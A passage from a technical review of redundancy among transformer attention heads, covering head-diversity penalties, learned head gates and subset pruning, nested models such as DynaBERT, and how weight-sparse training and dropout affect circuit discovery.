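Some of the lower similarity between attention patterns could also come from removing a background that all the heads share. Suppose two heads attend to three words with weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Both put most of their weight on the first word, and their cosine similarity is 0.91. Subtracting 0.8 times the pattern (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) from each gives (0.04, 0.18, −0.02) and (0.04, −0.02, 0.18), which have a similarity of −0.16. The similarity drops sharply, but the heads already differed before the subtraction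 in how they weighted the second and third words.

Removing this background could still be useful. In Sagitova and colleagues' model, surplus heads add noise because standard softmax forces them to attend to something. A differential head can avoid adding this noise by making its two attention patterns nearly cancel.

Kong and colleagues also found that importance was spread more evenly over the heads in the Differential Transformer. As with HeadMask, this could happen whether the heads have separate functions or are equally important duplicates. Removing heads in groups would be a better test of which is true.

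They then added a similar subtraction to language models that were already trained, mainly in heads that seemed to contribute little, and trained them further on less than a billion tokens. The average score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 11 tests rose from 60.2% to 64.2%, while other fine-tuning methods using the same text reached at most 61.9%. But 2.4 of the 4 points came from one test of working out what pronouns refer to, where the score rose from 37.5% to 63.5%, so the gain is narrower than the average suggests. Higher accuracy also does not by itself show that the heads became less redundant.

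### Diversity penalties in language models

No one appears to have published a test of a head diversity penalty in pretraining a large language model, including in 2025 and 2026. In the nearest example, An and colleagues used repulsive attention to pretrain ELECTRA, a BERT-like model with only 14 million parameters, and applied it only to the first layer. The average score on eight language tasks rose from 80.0 to 80.3, with gains on six of the eight.

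Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025), in *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*, used a diversity penalty in a newer model, but not on attention heads. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B as several parallel streams, each with its own small set of trainable weights, and combined the results. They froze the original weights and trained on only 20 million tokens. The method improved scores on hallucination tests by an average of 14.6%.

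The best number of streams varied by task. Four worked best for spotting hallucinations in dialogue, question answering and summaries, but a single stream was best on three of four tests of factual knowledge. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar argue that averaging streams cancels errors only while the streams differ, and that streams eventually become more correlated as more are added. The same reasoning could apply to heads, but streams, which each process the full input, are much more like separate models than heads are.

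The form of their penalty also complicates the comparison, because its target does not separate duplicate heads. The penalty is based on Barlow Twins, which compares every feature of one representation with every feature of another. The standard version pushes the correlation between matching features towards 1 and all other correlations towards 0. *Multi-Head Attention Is a Multi-Player Game* uses the same target for heads, so that they share a common set of features. Such a penalty can reduce repetition among features, but two exact duplicate heads meet the target perfectly if the features within each are uncorrelated.

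No published study appears to have pruned heads in groups or searched for circuits after training with a diversity penalty, either. Pruning would help distinguish real separation from a change of coordinates. If the penalty has removed duplicate and backup heads, performance should fall after fewer heads are pruned than in an ordinary model. If training has only reversed or rotated the heads' coordinates, both models should lose performance at the same rate.

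## Can a model be trained to switch off the heads it does not need?

A model can learn to switch off most of its attention heads with little loss in performance if training penalizes it for each head it keeps and lets its other weights adapt. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, switched off 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian translation model and lost only 0.15 BLEU. DropHead also made translation models easier to prune, but by making each head less necessary, whereas penalizing heads tends to make the remaining ones more necessary.

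### Charging for every open gate

Voita and colleagues multiplied the output of each head *i* by a gate $g_i$. The gates are learned weights that do not depend on the input, so a head with a closed gate is off for every sentence. The natural penalty is the number of open gates, called the $L_0$ norm:

$$L_0(g_1,\ldots,g_h) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} [\,g_i \neq 0\,]$$

Training cannot use this count directly. An open gate adds 1 to the count whether its value is 0.9 or 0.001, and a gate adds 0 only when its value is exactly 0. The count therefore has zero slope wherever a gate is open, so gradient descent has no direction in which to adjust it. Trying every combination of open and closed gates is also impractical, because 48 heads allow about 280 trillion of them.

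Penalising the size of the gates would provide a gradient, but training could shrink the gates without switching off any heads. A head with a gate of 0.01 and an output projection 100 times as large has the same effect as one with a gate of 1, but incurs almost no penalty.

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, solved the problem by making each gate random and penalising the probability that it is open. That probability changes smoothly even though the count does not. Their gates follow the hard concrete distribution, which can produce exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything between. Each training step draws a gate's value as follows:

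1. Draw a random number *u* between 0 and 1.
2. Compute $s = \operatorname{sigmoid}\big((\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \log\alpha)/\beta\big)$, which lies between 0 and 1.
3. Stretch the range slightly at both ends, to $\bar s = s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma$, with γ below 0 and ζ above 1.
4. Replace any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1.

The model learns a separate log α for each gate, and a higher value makes the gate more likely to be open. The temperature β controls how often the draws land near 0 or 1. With β = 0.5, γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1, a gate with log α = 0 is 0 when *u* is 0.2, 0.5 when *u* is 0.5, and 1 when *u* is 0.8. Stretching *s* makes exact zeros possible, since *s* itself never reaches 0.

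The probability that a gate is open has a simple formula:

$$P(g_i \neq 0) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\log\alpha_i - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

Voita and colleagues added these probabilities to the translation loss:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{h} P(g_i \neq 0)$$

The penalty weight λ sets how much an open head adds to the training loss. Suppose that closing one head's gate completely would raise the translation loss by 0.020, and closing it partway would raise it proportionally less. The table gives the expected total loss, including the penalty, for three settings of the gate, using the values of β, γ and ζ above.

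| | Mostly open (log α = 3) | Undecided (log α = 0) | Mostly closed (log α = −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being open | 98.5% | 76.8% | 14.2% |
| Cost when λ = 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Cost when λ = 0.02 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| Cost when λ = 0.04 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.025 |

The setting with the lowest total loss changes from open to closed once the penalty for keeping a head exceeds roughly how much the head reduces the model's error. When open and closed give nearly the same loss, an undecided gate gives the highest loss. This fits what Voita and colleagues saw in training, where almost every gate ended up fully open or fully closed. They attributed this to the random noise, which discourages the model from relying on intermediate values. After training, they set each gate to 0 or 1, whichever was more likely, which left an ordinary transformer with fewer heads.

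Until a gate settles at open or closed, its randomness acts like head dropout and encourages the model to keep a redundant head as a backup. This effect fades as the gates settle, but the penalty for keeping the extra head remains.

### How many heads survived

Voita and colleagues added the gates to a fully trained translation model and continued training. In their first experiment, they gated only the encoder and froze the decoder so that it could not take over functions from the encoder heads. On WMT, a standard translation dataset, the model kept 10 of 48 encoder heads and stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the original. On film and television subtitles, it kept 4 of 48 and lost 0.25 BLEU. The subtitle sentences averaged 8 tokens and the WMT sentences 24, which may be why subtitles needed fewer heads.

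They then gated all 144 heads: 48 in the encoder, 48 within the decoder and 48 carrying information from the encoder to the decoder. For each pruned model, they also trained a model from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer.

| Data | Heads kept | Encoder / decoder / encoder-to-decoder | BLEU, pruned | BLEU, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 144 | 48 / 48 / 48 | 29.6 (unpruned) | – |
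| WMT | 75 | 14 / 31 / 30 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| WMT | 58 | 12 / 21 / 25 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| WMT | 36 | 8 / 13 / 15 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| WMT | 26 | 5 / 9 / 12 | 28.90 | 28.41 |
| Subtitles | 144 | 48 / 48 / 48 | 32.4 (unpruned) | – |
| Subtitles | 104 | 27 / 31 / 46 | 32.24 | 32.23 |
| Subtitles | 61 | 13 / 17 / 31 | 32.23 | 31.98 |
| Subtitles | 28 | 6 / 9 / 13 | 32.27 | 31.84 |

Removing nearly half of the heads from the WMT model caused no loss of quality, and removing four-fifths from the subtitle model lowered BLEU by about 0.1. Encoder heads were removed first, while encoder-to-decoder heads mostly remained longest, in line with Michel and colleagues' finding that translation depends most on these heads.

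The models trained from scratch scored lower than the pruned models in every comparison, by up to 0.5 BLEU. Surplus heads may help a model learn even if it can do without them later. In Singh and colleagues' small network, for example, extra induction heads sped up learning. However, the pruned models had trained for longer, which could explain part of the gap. In early tests, applying the penalty from the start of training also scored 0.2 to 0.6 BLEU lower than adding it to a trained model.

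Some of the closed heads had been in use before pruning. Voita and colleagues had identified heads that attended to a neighbouring word, heads that linked words by grammar (such as a verb and its subject) and a head that picked out rare words. Several heads tracked the same grammatical relation. When 17 encoder heads remained, all these functions were still present. With fewer heads, some functions moved, and heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammar as well. The encoder's feed-forward blocks were also still training and could have taken over some of the work. The figure of 38 closed heads therefore shows how many heads the encoder could lose by reorganising, which is more than it could originally spare.

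Researchers have since used similar gates in language models. *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) trained gates on GPT-Neo and BLOOM for English-to-French translation, which closed about 10% of the heads. Most of the closed heads in GPT-Neo were in later layers, while those in BLOOM were spread throughout. The 10% reflects the chosen penalty weight of 0.01, so the models did not necessarily need the other 90%. According to *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (2026), a method called Sheared LLaMA learns which parts to remove while pretraining continues, which gives the remaining weights much more text to adapt on.

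### Fixing the number of heads in advance

The penalty weight λ controls the number of surviving heads only indirectly. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021) applied Voita and colleagues' method to BERT in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* and found λ hard to tune. Raising it from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number of heads from 30 to 11, and a higher penalty sometimes left more heads than a lower one. However small they made λ, no more than 117 of the 144 heads survived. The example above suggests one reason for the erratic counts. Near the tipping point, a gate may settle either open or closed, because both settings give a lower total loss than anything between them.

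Their alternative, differentiable subset pruning, lets the user choose the number of heads, *K*. Each head has a learned importance score, $w_h$. At each training step, the method adds random noise to the scores and selects the *K* highest. A hard selection has no useful slope either, so the method replaces it with *K* rounds of softmax. The noisy scores are the starting values $r_h^{(1)}$, and round *k* computes

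$$g_h^{(k)} = \operatorname{softmax}_h\big(r_h^{(k)}/\tau\big), \qquad r_h^{(k+1)} = r_h^{(k)} + \log\big(1-g_h^{(k)}\big)$$

The gate for head *h* is the sum of its values across all rounds. The logarithm sharply lowers the score of any head that an earlier round selected, so the next round tends to select a different one. Each round's values add up to 1, so the gates add up to *K*.

With *K* = 2 and no noise, three heads with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have gates of 0.99, 0.87 and 0.14 at a temperature τ of 0.5, and almost exactly 1, 1 and 0 at 0.1. The temperature starts high and gradually falls during training. When Li, Cotterell and Sachan kept 12 heads in BERT, the selection stopped changing after about 14,000 steps, and the rest of training improved the model with those heads. Without the falling temperature, the selection kept changing.

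They tested a joint version, which trains the scores and the model's weights together, and a pipelined version, which learns the scores after training and leaves the weights unchanged. The table compares BERT's accuracy on the sentence-pair test MNLI using both versions, Voita and colleagues' gates, and Michel and colleagues' importance score, which also leaves the weights unchanged.

| Heads kept (of 144) | Michel's score | Subset pruning, pipelined | Voita's gates | Subset pruning, joint |
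|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 84.6% | 84.4% | 84.2% | 85.0% |
| 48 | 79.3% | 79.1% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| 24 | 47.5% | 70.7% | 81.0% | 81.5% |
| 12 | 40.6% | 56.3% | 76.9% | 79.7% |
| 1 | 34.3% | 43.3% | 62.1% | 61.8% |

This comparison helps separate the effect of choosing the right heads from the effect of adapting the model to them. With 24 heads left, learned scores did 23 percentage points better than Michel's score on the same fixed weights, and joint training added another 11. With 12 heads left, learned scores gained 16 points and joint training added another 23. As more heads are removed, performance depends increasingly on adapting those that remain.

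The choice between a penalty and a fixed number of heads mattered much less. The two joint methods performed about equally until fewer than a sixth of the heads remained. To match the head counts, the researchers had to add or remove a few heads after training with Voita's gates, which could have put that method at a slight disadvantage.

The joint methods gave similar results on a German-to-English translation model with 72 heads. With 24 heads left, the model reached 33.4 BLEU using Voita's gates and 33.7 using joint subset pruning, compared with about 34 to 35 when nearly all heads were kept. Pruning by Michel's score gave surprisingly poor results, with BLEU falling to 11.2 with 60 heads left. Michel and colleagues got far better results on a similar model, so this baseline probably understates how well their method works in translation.

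With a single head, BERT scores 62%, well above the one-third expected from guessing among three answers. The word vectors and feed-forward blocks evidently account for much of the accuracy on this test, so a good score after heavy pruning does not show that the remaining heads have taken over everything the pruned heads did.

### Penalties on a head's weights

Training can also switch off parts of a model without gates, by penalising weights in groups. A group penalty treats all the weights in a group as a unit and pushes the whole unit to zero. One version adds up the absolute values of the weights in each group *G* and takes the square root:

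$$\text{penalty} = \sum_{G}\Big(\sum_{w\in G}|w|\Big)^{1/2}$$

Because of the square root, the penalty pushes a group toward zero more strongly as the group shrinks. If a group's absolute values total 4, a small reduction in the total lowers the penalty by a quarter of that reduction. If they total 0.04, the same reduction lowers the penalty by two and a half times as much as the total falls. Training therefore drives groups that matter little to zero and barely affects large ones.

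*NeuroPrune* (2024) applies this penalty to attention layers, with each group containing the weights that all the heads in a layer apply to one entry of the residual stream. Zeroing a group removes that entry from every head's input but doesn't remove any heads. A separate step finds similar heads and removes the redundant ones, which targets duplicates more directly than a general penalty on heads does.

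For a group penalty to switch off heads by itself, each group would have to contain one head's weights, including its output projection. If the projection were left out, training could shrink the head's values and enlarge the projection to compensate, much as it could with a penalty on the size of gates. A hard concrete gate avoids this because its penalty depends only on whether the gate is open. Louizos and colleagues treat a gate shared by many weights as a form of group penalty.

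### Training several sizes at once

Gates usually produce one small model. Another approach puts the heads in order and trains the first few to work as a small model, the first several as a larger one, and so on. One set of weights then contains models of several sizes.

Hou, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DynaBERT*, did this with a BERT model already fine-tuned for a task. They estimated each head's importance from the effect of removing it and ordered the 12 heads in each layer from most to least important. They then trained the model at four widths, keeping the first 12, 9, 6 or 3 heads in each layer and the same fraction of the neurons in each feed-forward block. Every update combined the gradients from all four widths, and the smaller models learned to imitate the original model's outputs. The table shows the results with all 12 layers in place.

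| Test | Original BERT | 12 heads per layer | 6 heads | 3 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 84.8 | 84.9 | 84.7 | 83.9 |
| Whether a review is positive (SST-2) | 92.9 | 93.2 | 93.3 | 92.8 |
| The same question as MNLI, with less data (RTE) | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 68.6 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 58.1 | 59.7 | 58.4 | 50.9 |

Halving the width lowered scores very little on most tests. Cutting it to a quarter lowered them by 1 point on MNLI but nearly 9 on CoLA, so the number of heads a model can do without depends heavily on the task. The cuts also removed up to three-quarters of the feed-forward neurons, which may account for some of the loss. Halving the number of layers usually lowered scores more than halving the width.

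Unlike head dropout, this kind of training does little to encourage heads to duplicate one another. In DynaBERT, the first three heads are always present together, and the fourth is never present without them, so duplicating any of the first three would add nothing. The last three heads are present in only one of the four widths, so the smaller models cannot rely on them. The most important functions should therefore move into the first heads, while later heads add refinements. A direct test would be to remove the first three heads from a full-width model and measure how well it performs with the other nine.

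Image researchers adopted a similar design. *ThinkingViT* (2025) describes a vision transformer of adjustable size and cites an earlier one, HydraViT, whose paper is subtitled "Stacking heads for a scalable ViT".

The newest language models of this kind are much larger, but most of their savings come from parts other than attention heads. *Nemotron Elastic*, from the chip company NVIDIA, ranks heads by the size of their activations and can drop the lowest-ranked ones, along with feed-forward neurons, layers and entries of the residual stream. A small network called a router learns what to cut for each model size. After training on 110 billion tokens, the nested models with 6, 9 and 12 billion parameters averaged 70.6, 76.0 and 77.4 on six tests of reasoning and knowledge. Separately produced models with 9 and 12 billion parameters had the same averages as their nested counterparts, so nesting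 had almost no effect on the scores at those two sizes.

The three sizes competed for the shared weights. When the final phase of training gave all three equal time, the largest scored 72.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. When the largest received half the training, it scored 75.8%, and the smaller models also did slightly better on that test.

*Star Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a model with 30 billion parameters that contains models of 23 and 12 billion. On AIME 2025 the three scored 88.5%, 85.6% and 78.5%, and the original model scored 87.9%. All three keep all 32 attention heads and differ only in the width of the residual stream and the feed-forward blocks. Removing heads would probably save little, because the model has only six self-attention layers and relies mainly on another mechanism, Mamba, to move information between positions.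 Keeping the attention layers intact also helps the sizes share stored keys and values when one takes over from another partway through an answer. *Star Elastic* therefore provides strong evidence that models can be nested, but none about whether attention heads can be.

Two designs from late 2026 nest the heads. In *ShellElastic* (2026), each smaller model uses the first heads of the larger one. *ShellElastic* contrasts this with MatFormer, an earlier design that varies only the feed-forward width and leaves attention unchanged. *Prefix-LM* (2026) divides the heads into ordered groups, and model *s* uses the first *s* groups. In both designs, earlier groups never use the outputs of later groups, so the smaller model performs exactly the same computation whether it runs alone or inside the larger one.

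This restriction rules out one kind of self-repair. A head in the first group does not receive the output of any head in the second, even indirectly, so it cannot respond when one of those heads is removed. It could still duplicate a head in the second group, but it cannot act as a backup for it. A head in the second group could act as a backup for one in the first, although training on complete groups never rewards this.

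### Two ways of being easy to prune

A model can be easy to prune because many heads do the same work, or because a few heads do all of it. Suppose two models have eight heads each and need a total output of at least 1, with anything above 1 making no difference. In the first, every head writes 0.5. In the second, two heads write 0.5 and six write nothing. Engineers could cut the first model to any two heads without loss, but in the second they would have to keep the two that write 0.5.

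| Six heads removed | Work copied across heads | Work packed into a few heads |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 0.25 on average |
| The least important | 1 | 1 |
| The most important | 1 | 0 |

Pruning studies usually remove the least important heads, but this is the only test in the table that doesn't distinguish the two models. Removing the most important heads shows the difference most clearly. DropHead made translation models more like the one in the first column, and LayerDrop has a similar effect for whole layers. Pruning of the kind Voita and colleagues introduced makes models more like the one in the second column. In the pruned summarisation model, for example, removing any one of several surviving heads reduced quality.

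Ordinary models seem to lie between the two. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that removing a small share of a transformer's parts at random does little harm, while removing too many heads lowers accuracy. If an ordinary encoder had 10 essential heads and 38 idle ones, removing five at random would hit at least one essential head about 71% of the time. The fact that random removal does little harm therefore suggests that many heads make small or overlapping contributions.

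Retraining after removal makes it harder to tell a packed model from a copied one, because a model that has lost its important heads can rebuild their functions in others. Engineers can tell which kind they have by removing heads with the weights fixed and comparing all three orders of removal. The answer matters most when they do not control which heads go missing. A packed model suits someone who wants the smallest model that works, but a copied one is safer if parts may fail unpredictably.

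## Which training choices make circuits easier to locate?

Training a transformer with most of its weights held at zero makes its circuits much smaller. The evidence for this is stronger than for any other training choice. Pretraining without dropout may also help, but nobody appears to have tested it with a circuit search. Either choice could work by reducing the overlap between heads, but most of the evidence on zeroed weights supports a simpler explanation, that each part of the model has fewer connections.

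### How redundancy hides heads from a search

Most circuit searches remove a part by replacing its output, and keep it in the circuit only if the behaviour changes. This fails when either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour. In the earlier toy example, removing either of the duplicate heads A and B left the readout at 1, so such a search would discard the two heads responsible for it.

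Some searches test parts one at a time and leave out each part they discard. If such a search discards A first, removing B then lowers the readout to 0, so the search keeps B. If it discards B first, it keeps A.

Restoring heads one at a time, by pasting each head's saved output into a run on a corrupted input, finds both duplicates. But this fails when the behaviour needs two heads together, because restoring one leaves the other's output at 0.

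| Search method | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one head, put it back, try the next | Finds neither | Finds both |
| Remove heads in turn, leaving out any that made no difference | Finds one | Finds both |
| Restore one head at a time in a corrupted run | Finds both | Finds neither |

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, built the "either is enough" case into a tiny transformer with one layer and two heads. If the heads write *x* and *y*, its output is

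$$1 - \operatorname{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. This is the same as min(1, *x* + *y*), the capped readout. None of the three search methods they tested found both heads.

The same problem makes searches unstable in a real model. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for circuits 30 times with different random seeds, using removal alone or removal combined with restoration. With a method that learns which connections to keep, two removal-only searches for 1,000-connection circuits in the name task differed on about 90 more connections than two combined searches did. With a faster method, which estimates each connection's effect separately, the difference was about 5. The faster method is consistent partly because it misses every connection that has a substitute.

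A circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when everything else is ablated, and necessary if ablating it destroys the behaviour. In the toy example, the smallest sufficient circuit contains only one of A and B, while a necessary circuit has to contain both. In GPT-2 small, the combined search found circuits about as sufficient as those found by removal alone, and ablating them damaged the behaviour more.

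Restoration tends to miss backup heads, but they are less of a problem for removal. Heimersheim and Nanda note that even with the 70% compensation measured in Chinchilla, the remaining 30% of the effect is usually large enough to see.

A training method that prevented duplicates, as diversity penalties are meant to, would make all of these searches more reliable.

### Pretraining without dropout

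Liu and colleagues pretrained BERT with dropout rates of 0 and 0.1. They also pretrained Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, mainly at rates of 0 and 0.3, and tried "early dropout", which stops after the first 35% of training. The models without dropout predicted text better. The Pythia models without it were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the BERT models without it were better at answering questions and slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Early dropout was worse than no dropout. In the larger Pythia model, a rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3.

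Leaving out dropout therefore has no downside in these tests. It is harder to establish whether it also makes a model easier to decompose. Liu and colleagues studied this question by editing facts in the BERT models. If a model stores a fact in several places, editing one copy may leave others that still produce the old answer.

They took facts that a model can complete in many phrasings, such as "[B] is the [R] of [A]", and shuffled the answers within each type of fact. They then trained the model to give the new answers and tested it on phrasings that the training had not used. They compared two editing methods:

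- MEND changes the model's weights. Ordinary fine-tuning on a new fact would produce a gradient, and MEND trains a small extra network to convert that gradient into a more precise change to a feed-forward layer. The extra network learns to make the new answer likely while leaving the model's predictions about unrelated facts alone.
- ReFT leaves the weights alone and changes the vectors that pass through the model. It replaces a vector *h* with $h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$, where the rows of *R* are perpendicular directions of length 1. This overwrites the part of *h* that lies along those directions, four of them in this experiment, and keeps the rest.

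After enough pretraining, MEND succeeded more often on the model trained without dropout than on the one trained with it. The difference was small but consistent across five random seeds. ReFT worked equally well on both models.

Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, which makes it harder to edit. They did not count copies, so this remains a hypothesis. The model without dropout was also a better language model, which alone might make it easier to edit. Liu and colleagues attribute the ReFT result to ReFT's use of perpendicular directions, which should make the distance between pieces of stored knowledge matter less.

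These tests are about stored facts, which researchers usually trace to feed-forward layers, so they provide no direct evidence about attention heads. If dropout does create copies of facts, searching for the source of a fact by removing components would have the same problem as it did with heads A and B. Liu and colleagues did not run such a search.

### Dropout and superposition

Superposition, like redundancy, makes circuits harder to find. In superposition, a network represents more features (properties of its input) than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. For example, two neurons can represent five features if the five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Each neuron then responds to several unrelated features, so it appears in the circuits for several unrelated behaviours.

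*Superposition and Dropout*, an undated forum post, describes an experiment on how dropout affects superposition. The experiment applied dropout to the hidden neurons of toy autoencoders, which squeeze a list of features through a few hidden neurons and then try to reconstruct the list. With five features, two hidden neurons and no dropout, the network arranged all five features in a pentagon when they were sparse, meaning that most were absent from any given input. With dropout, it never represented all five. At most, it placed features in opposite pairs, with each feature lined up with a single neuron.

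The likely reason is that dropout is more likely to disturb a feature that depends on more neurons. At a dropout rate of 0.15, a feature that uses one neuron is unaffected 85% of the time, while a feature spread over five is unaffected 44%.

However, dropout slightly increased superposition when features were common and differed in importance, because the network began to represent minor features weakly instead of ignoring them. Dropout also made reconstruction worse, and more training did not close the gap. A network trained without dropout and stopped at the same level of performance still had much more superposition, so the worse reconstruction doesn't explain the reduced superposition with dropout.

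A reader of the post suggested that dropout in a transformer might reduce superposition inside each component while creating copies of the same computation in different components. That would make individual neurons easier to interpret but circuits harder to find by removing components. The post's toy networks have one hidden layer and no attention heads, so they can't be used to test the idea.

### Holding most weights at zero

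In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained GPT-2-style models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

After every training update, their method keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually keeps fewer over roughly the first half of training. A zeroed weight can return later if an update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers also tried applying the hard concrete gates of Louizos and colleagues to individual weights, but this gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity.

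Each of the 20 simple tasks written to find circuits makes the model choose between two ways of continuing some code. In one task, the model has to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, matching the one that opened it. The circuits have very small parts. A node is one neuron, one entry of a head's query, key or value vector, or one entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes.

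The search gives each node a mask that is either 0 or 1, and freezes every node with a mask of 0 at its average activation. It then trains the masks to minimise

$$\text{task loss} + c \times (\text{number of nodes kept})$$

The weight *c* sets the penalty for keeping a node. A mask that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful slope, so the method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead when it updates the masks. The researchers usually looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

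Circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first feed-forward block, one neuron detects the opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so it attends to the opening mark, and the second neuron's signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the end of the string.

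Gao and colleagues also checked that their circuits were necessary. When they ablated only the circuit's nodes, performance on the task collapsed. This rules out a complete and independent second circuit for the same task, but not duplicate heads. If two heads read from the quotation-mark detector, the smallest circuit would include the detector and one of the heads. Ablating that circuit would also disable the other head by removing its input.

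At least one sparse model contained overlapping heads. When the model predicts whether a list closes with one bracket or two, a head in layer 2 measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues found that one head in layer 3 does essentially the same thing and another copies the layer 2 result. Replacing layer 3's contribution with a rescaled version of layer 2's raised the pretraining loss by only 0.0007, while deleting layer 3's contribution raised it by 0.004. They left layer 3 out of their description of the circuit and scaled up layer 2 to compensate.

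The description still led to a correct prediction. Because the head takes an average, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model did close too few brackets on long lists, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

### What sparse weights cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Leo Gao's forum comment *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls this "a terrible cost". Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks.

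Sparsity also makes a model of a given size less capable. Gao and colleagues offset this by widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, which improved its predictions and shrank its circuits. But they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), both the scaling problem and the high cost remained in November 2026.

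Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In a small test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. If this works on a larger scale, developers could use a sparse model to study one important behaviour of a dense model, such as refusal, without training the dense model differently.

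### Whether the small circuits match the model

A small circuit is useful only if the model works the same way the circuit does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with less consistent results on the third. But the search could also find circuits for things the model does not do.

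In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that predicts "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, a rule that makes no sense in the stories. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, while the circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10. Given enough nodes, the search can apparently build a new computation by selecting which ones to delete.

Another circuit left out an attention pattern. In the full model, a head attends from the end of the sentence to the name, but in the circuit it attends equally to every word. It still produces the right answer because the search kept only value entries that respond to names.

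Drori also tested whether circuits generalise as the full model does. The task was completing sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". In the sentences used for the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. On sentences with two names of the same gender, only matching the first name works. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on these sentences, but many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that gave it a probability near zero. The searches differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data.

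Part of the problem is the final normalisation, which amplifies whatever is left after a deletion, as it does in self-repair. A few nodes can then perform a task that originally took many. When Drori held the normalisation at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger.

Drori mostly replaced deleted nodes with zeros, which usually gave smaller circuits, but acknowledged that the averages Gao and colleagues used might be more faithful. The criticism is of the search method, not sparse training. But the 16-fold difference depends on that kind of search, and it is unknown whether the difference would remain under a stricter one.

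### Interpreting single weights

If a sparse model's weights have clear functions, researchers might not need to search for circuits task by task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether weights have such functions in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one feed-forward weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places. For example, one weight mattered when the current word was "import" or "from".

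To test a rule *f*, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this undid:

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_0}$$

Here $L_0$ is the original loss, $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ is the loss with the weight restored only where the rule *f* applies. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves the loss 0.0001 above the original, the recovery is 0.9. They also tested restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply, which should undo little of the increase. A weight passed if restoring it where the rule applies undid at least 75% of the increase, restoring it elsewhere undid at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed reliably on ten new samples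 of text.

| Model | Weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M (dense) | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparse weights were about six times as likely to pass the test. The test shows when a weight matters but not what it computes, and most of the rules concern only one or two neighbouring words. A weight whose role depends on the meaning of a passage would fail even if that role were clear to a person.

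The test also removes one weight at a time, so, like a removal search, it would show no effect for a weight that has a perfect substitute. Removing single weights had smaller effects in the dense models, which could mean that their weights duplicate one another more or that each does a smaller part of the computation.

### Fewer connections or less overlap?

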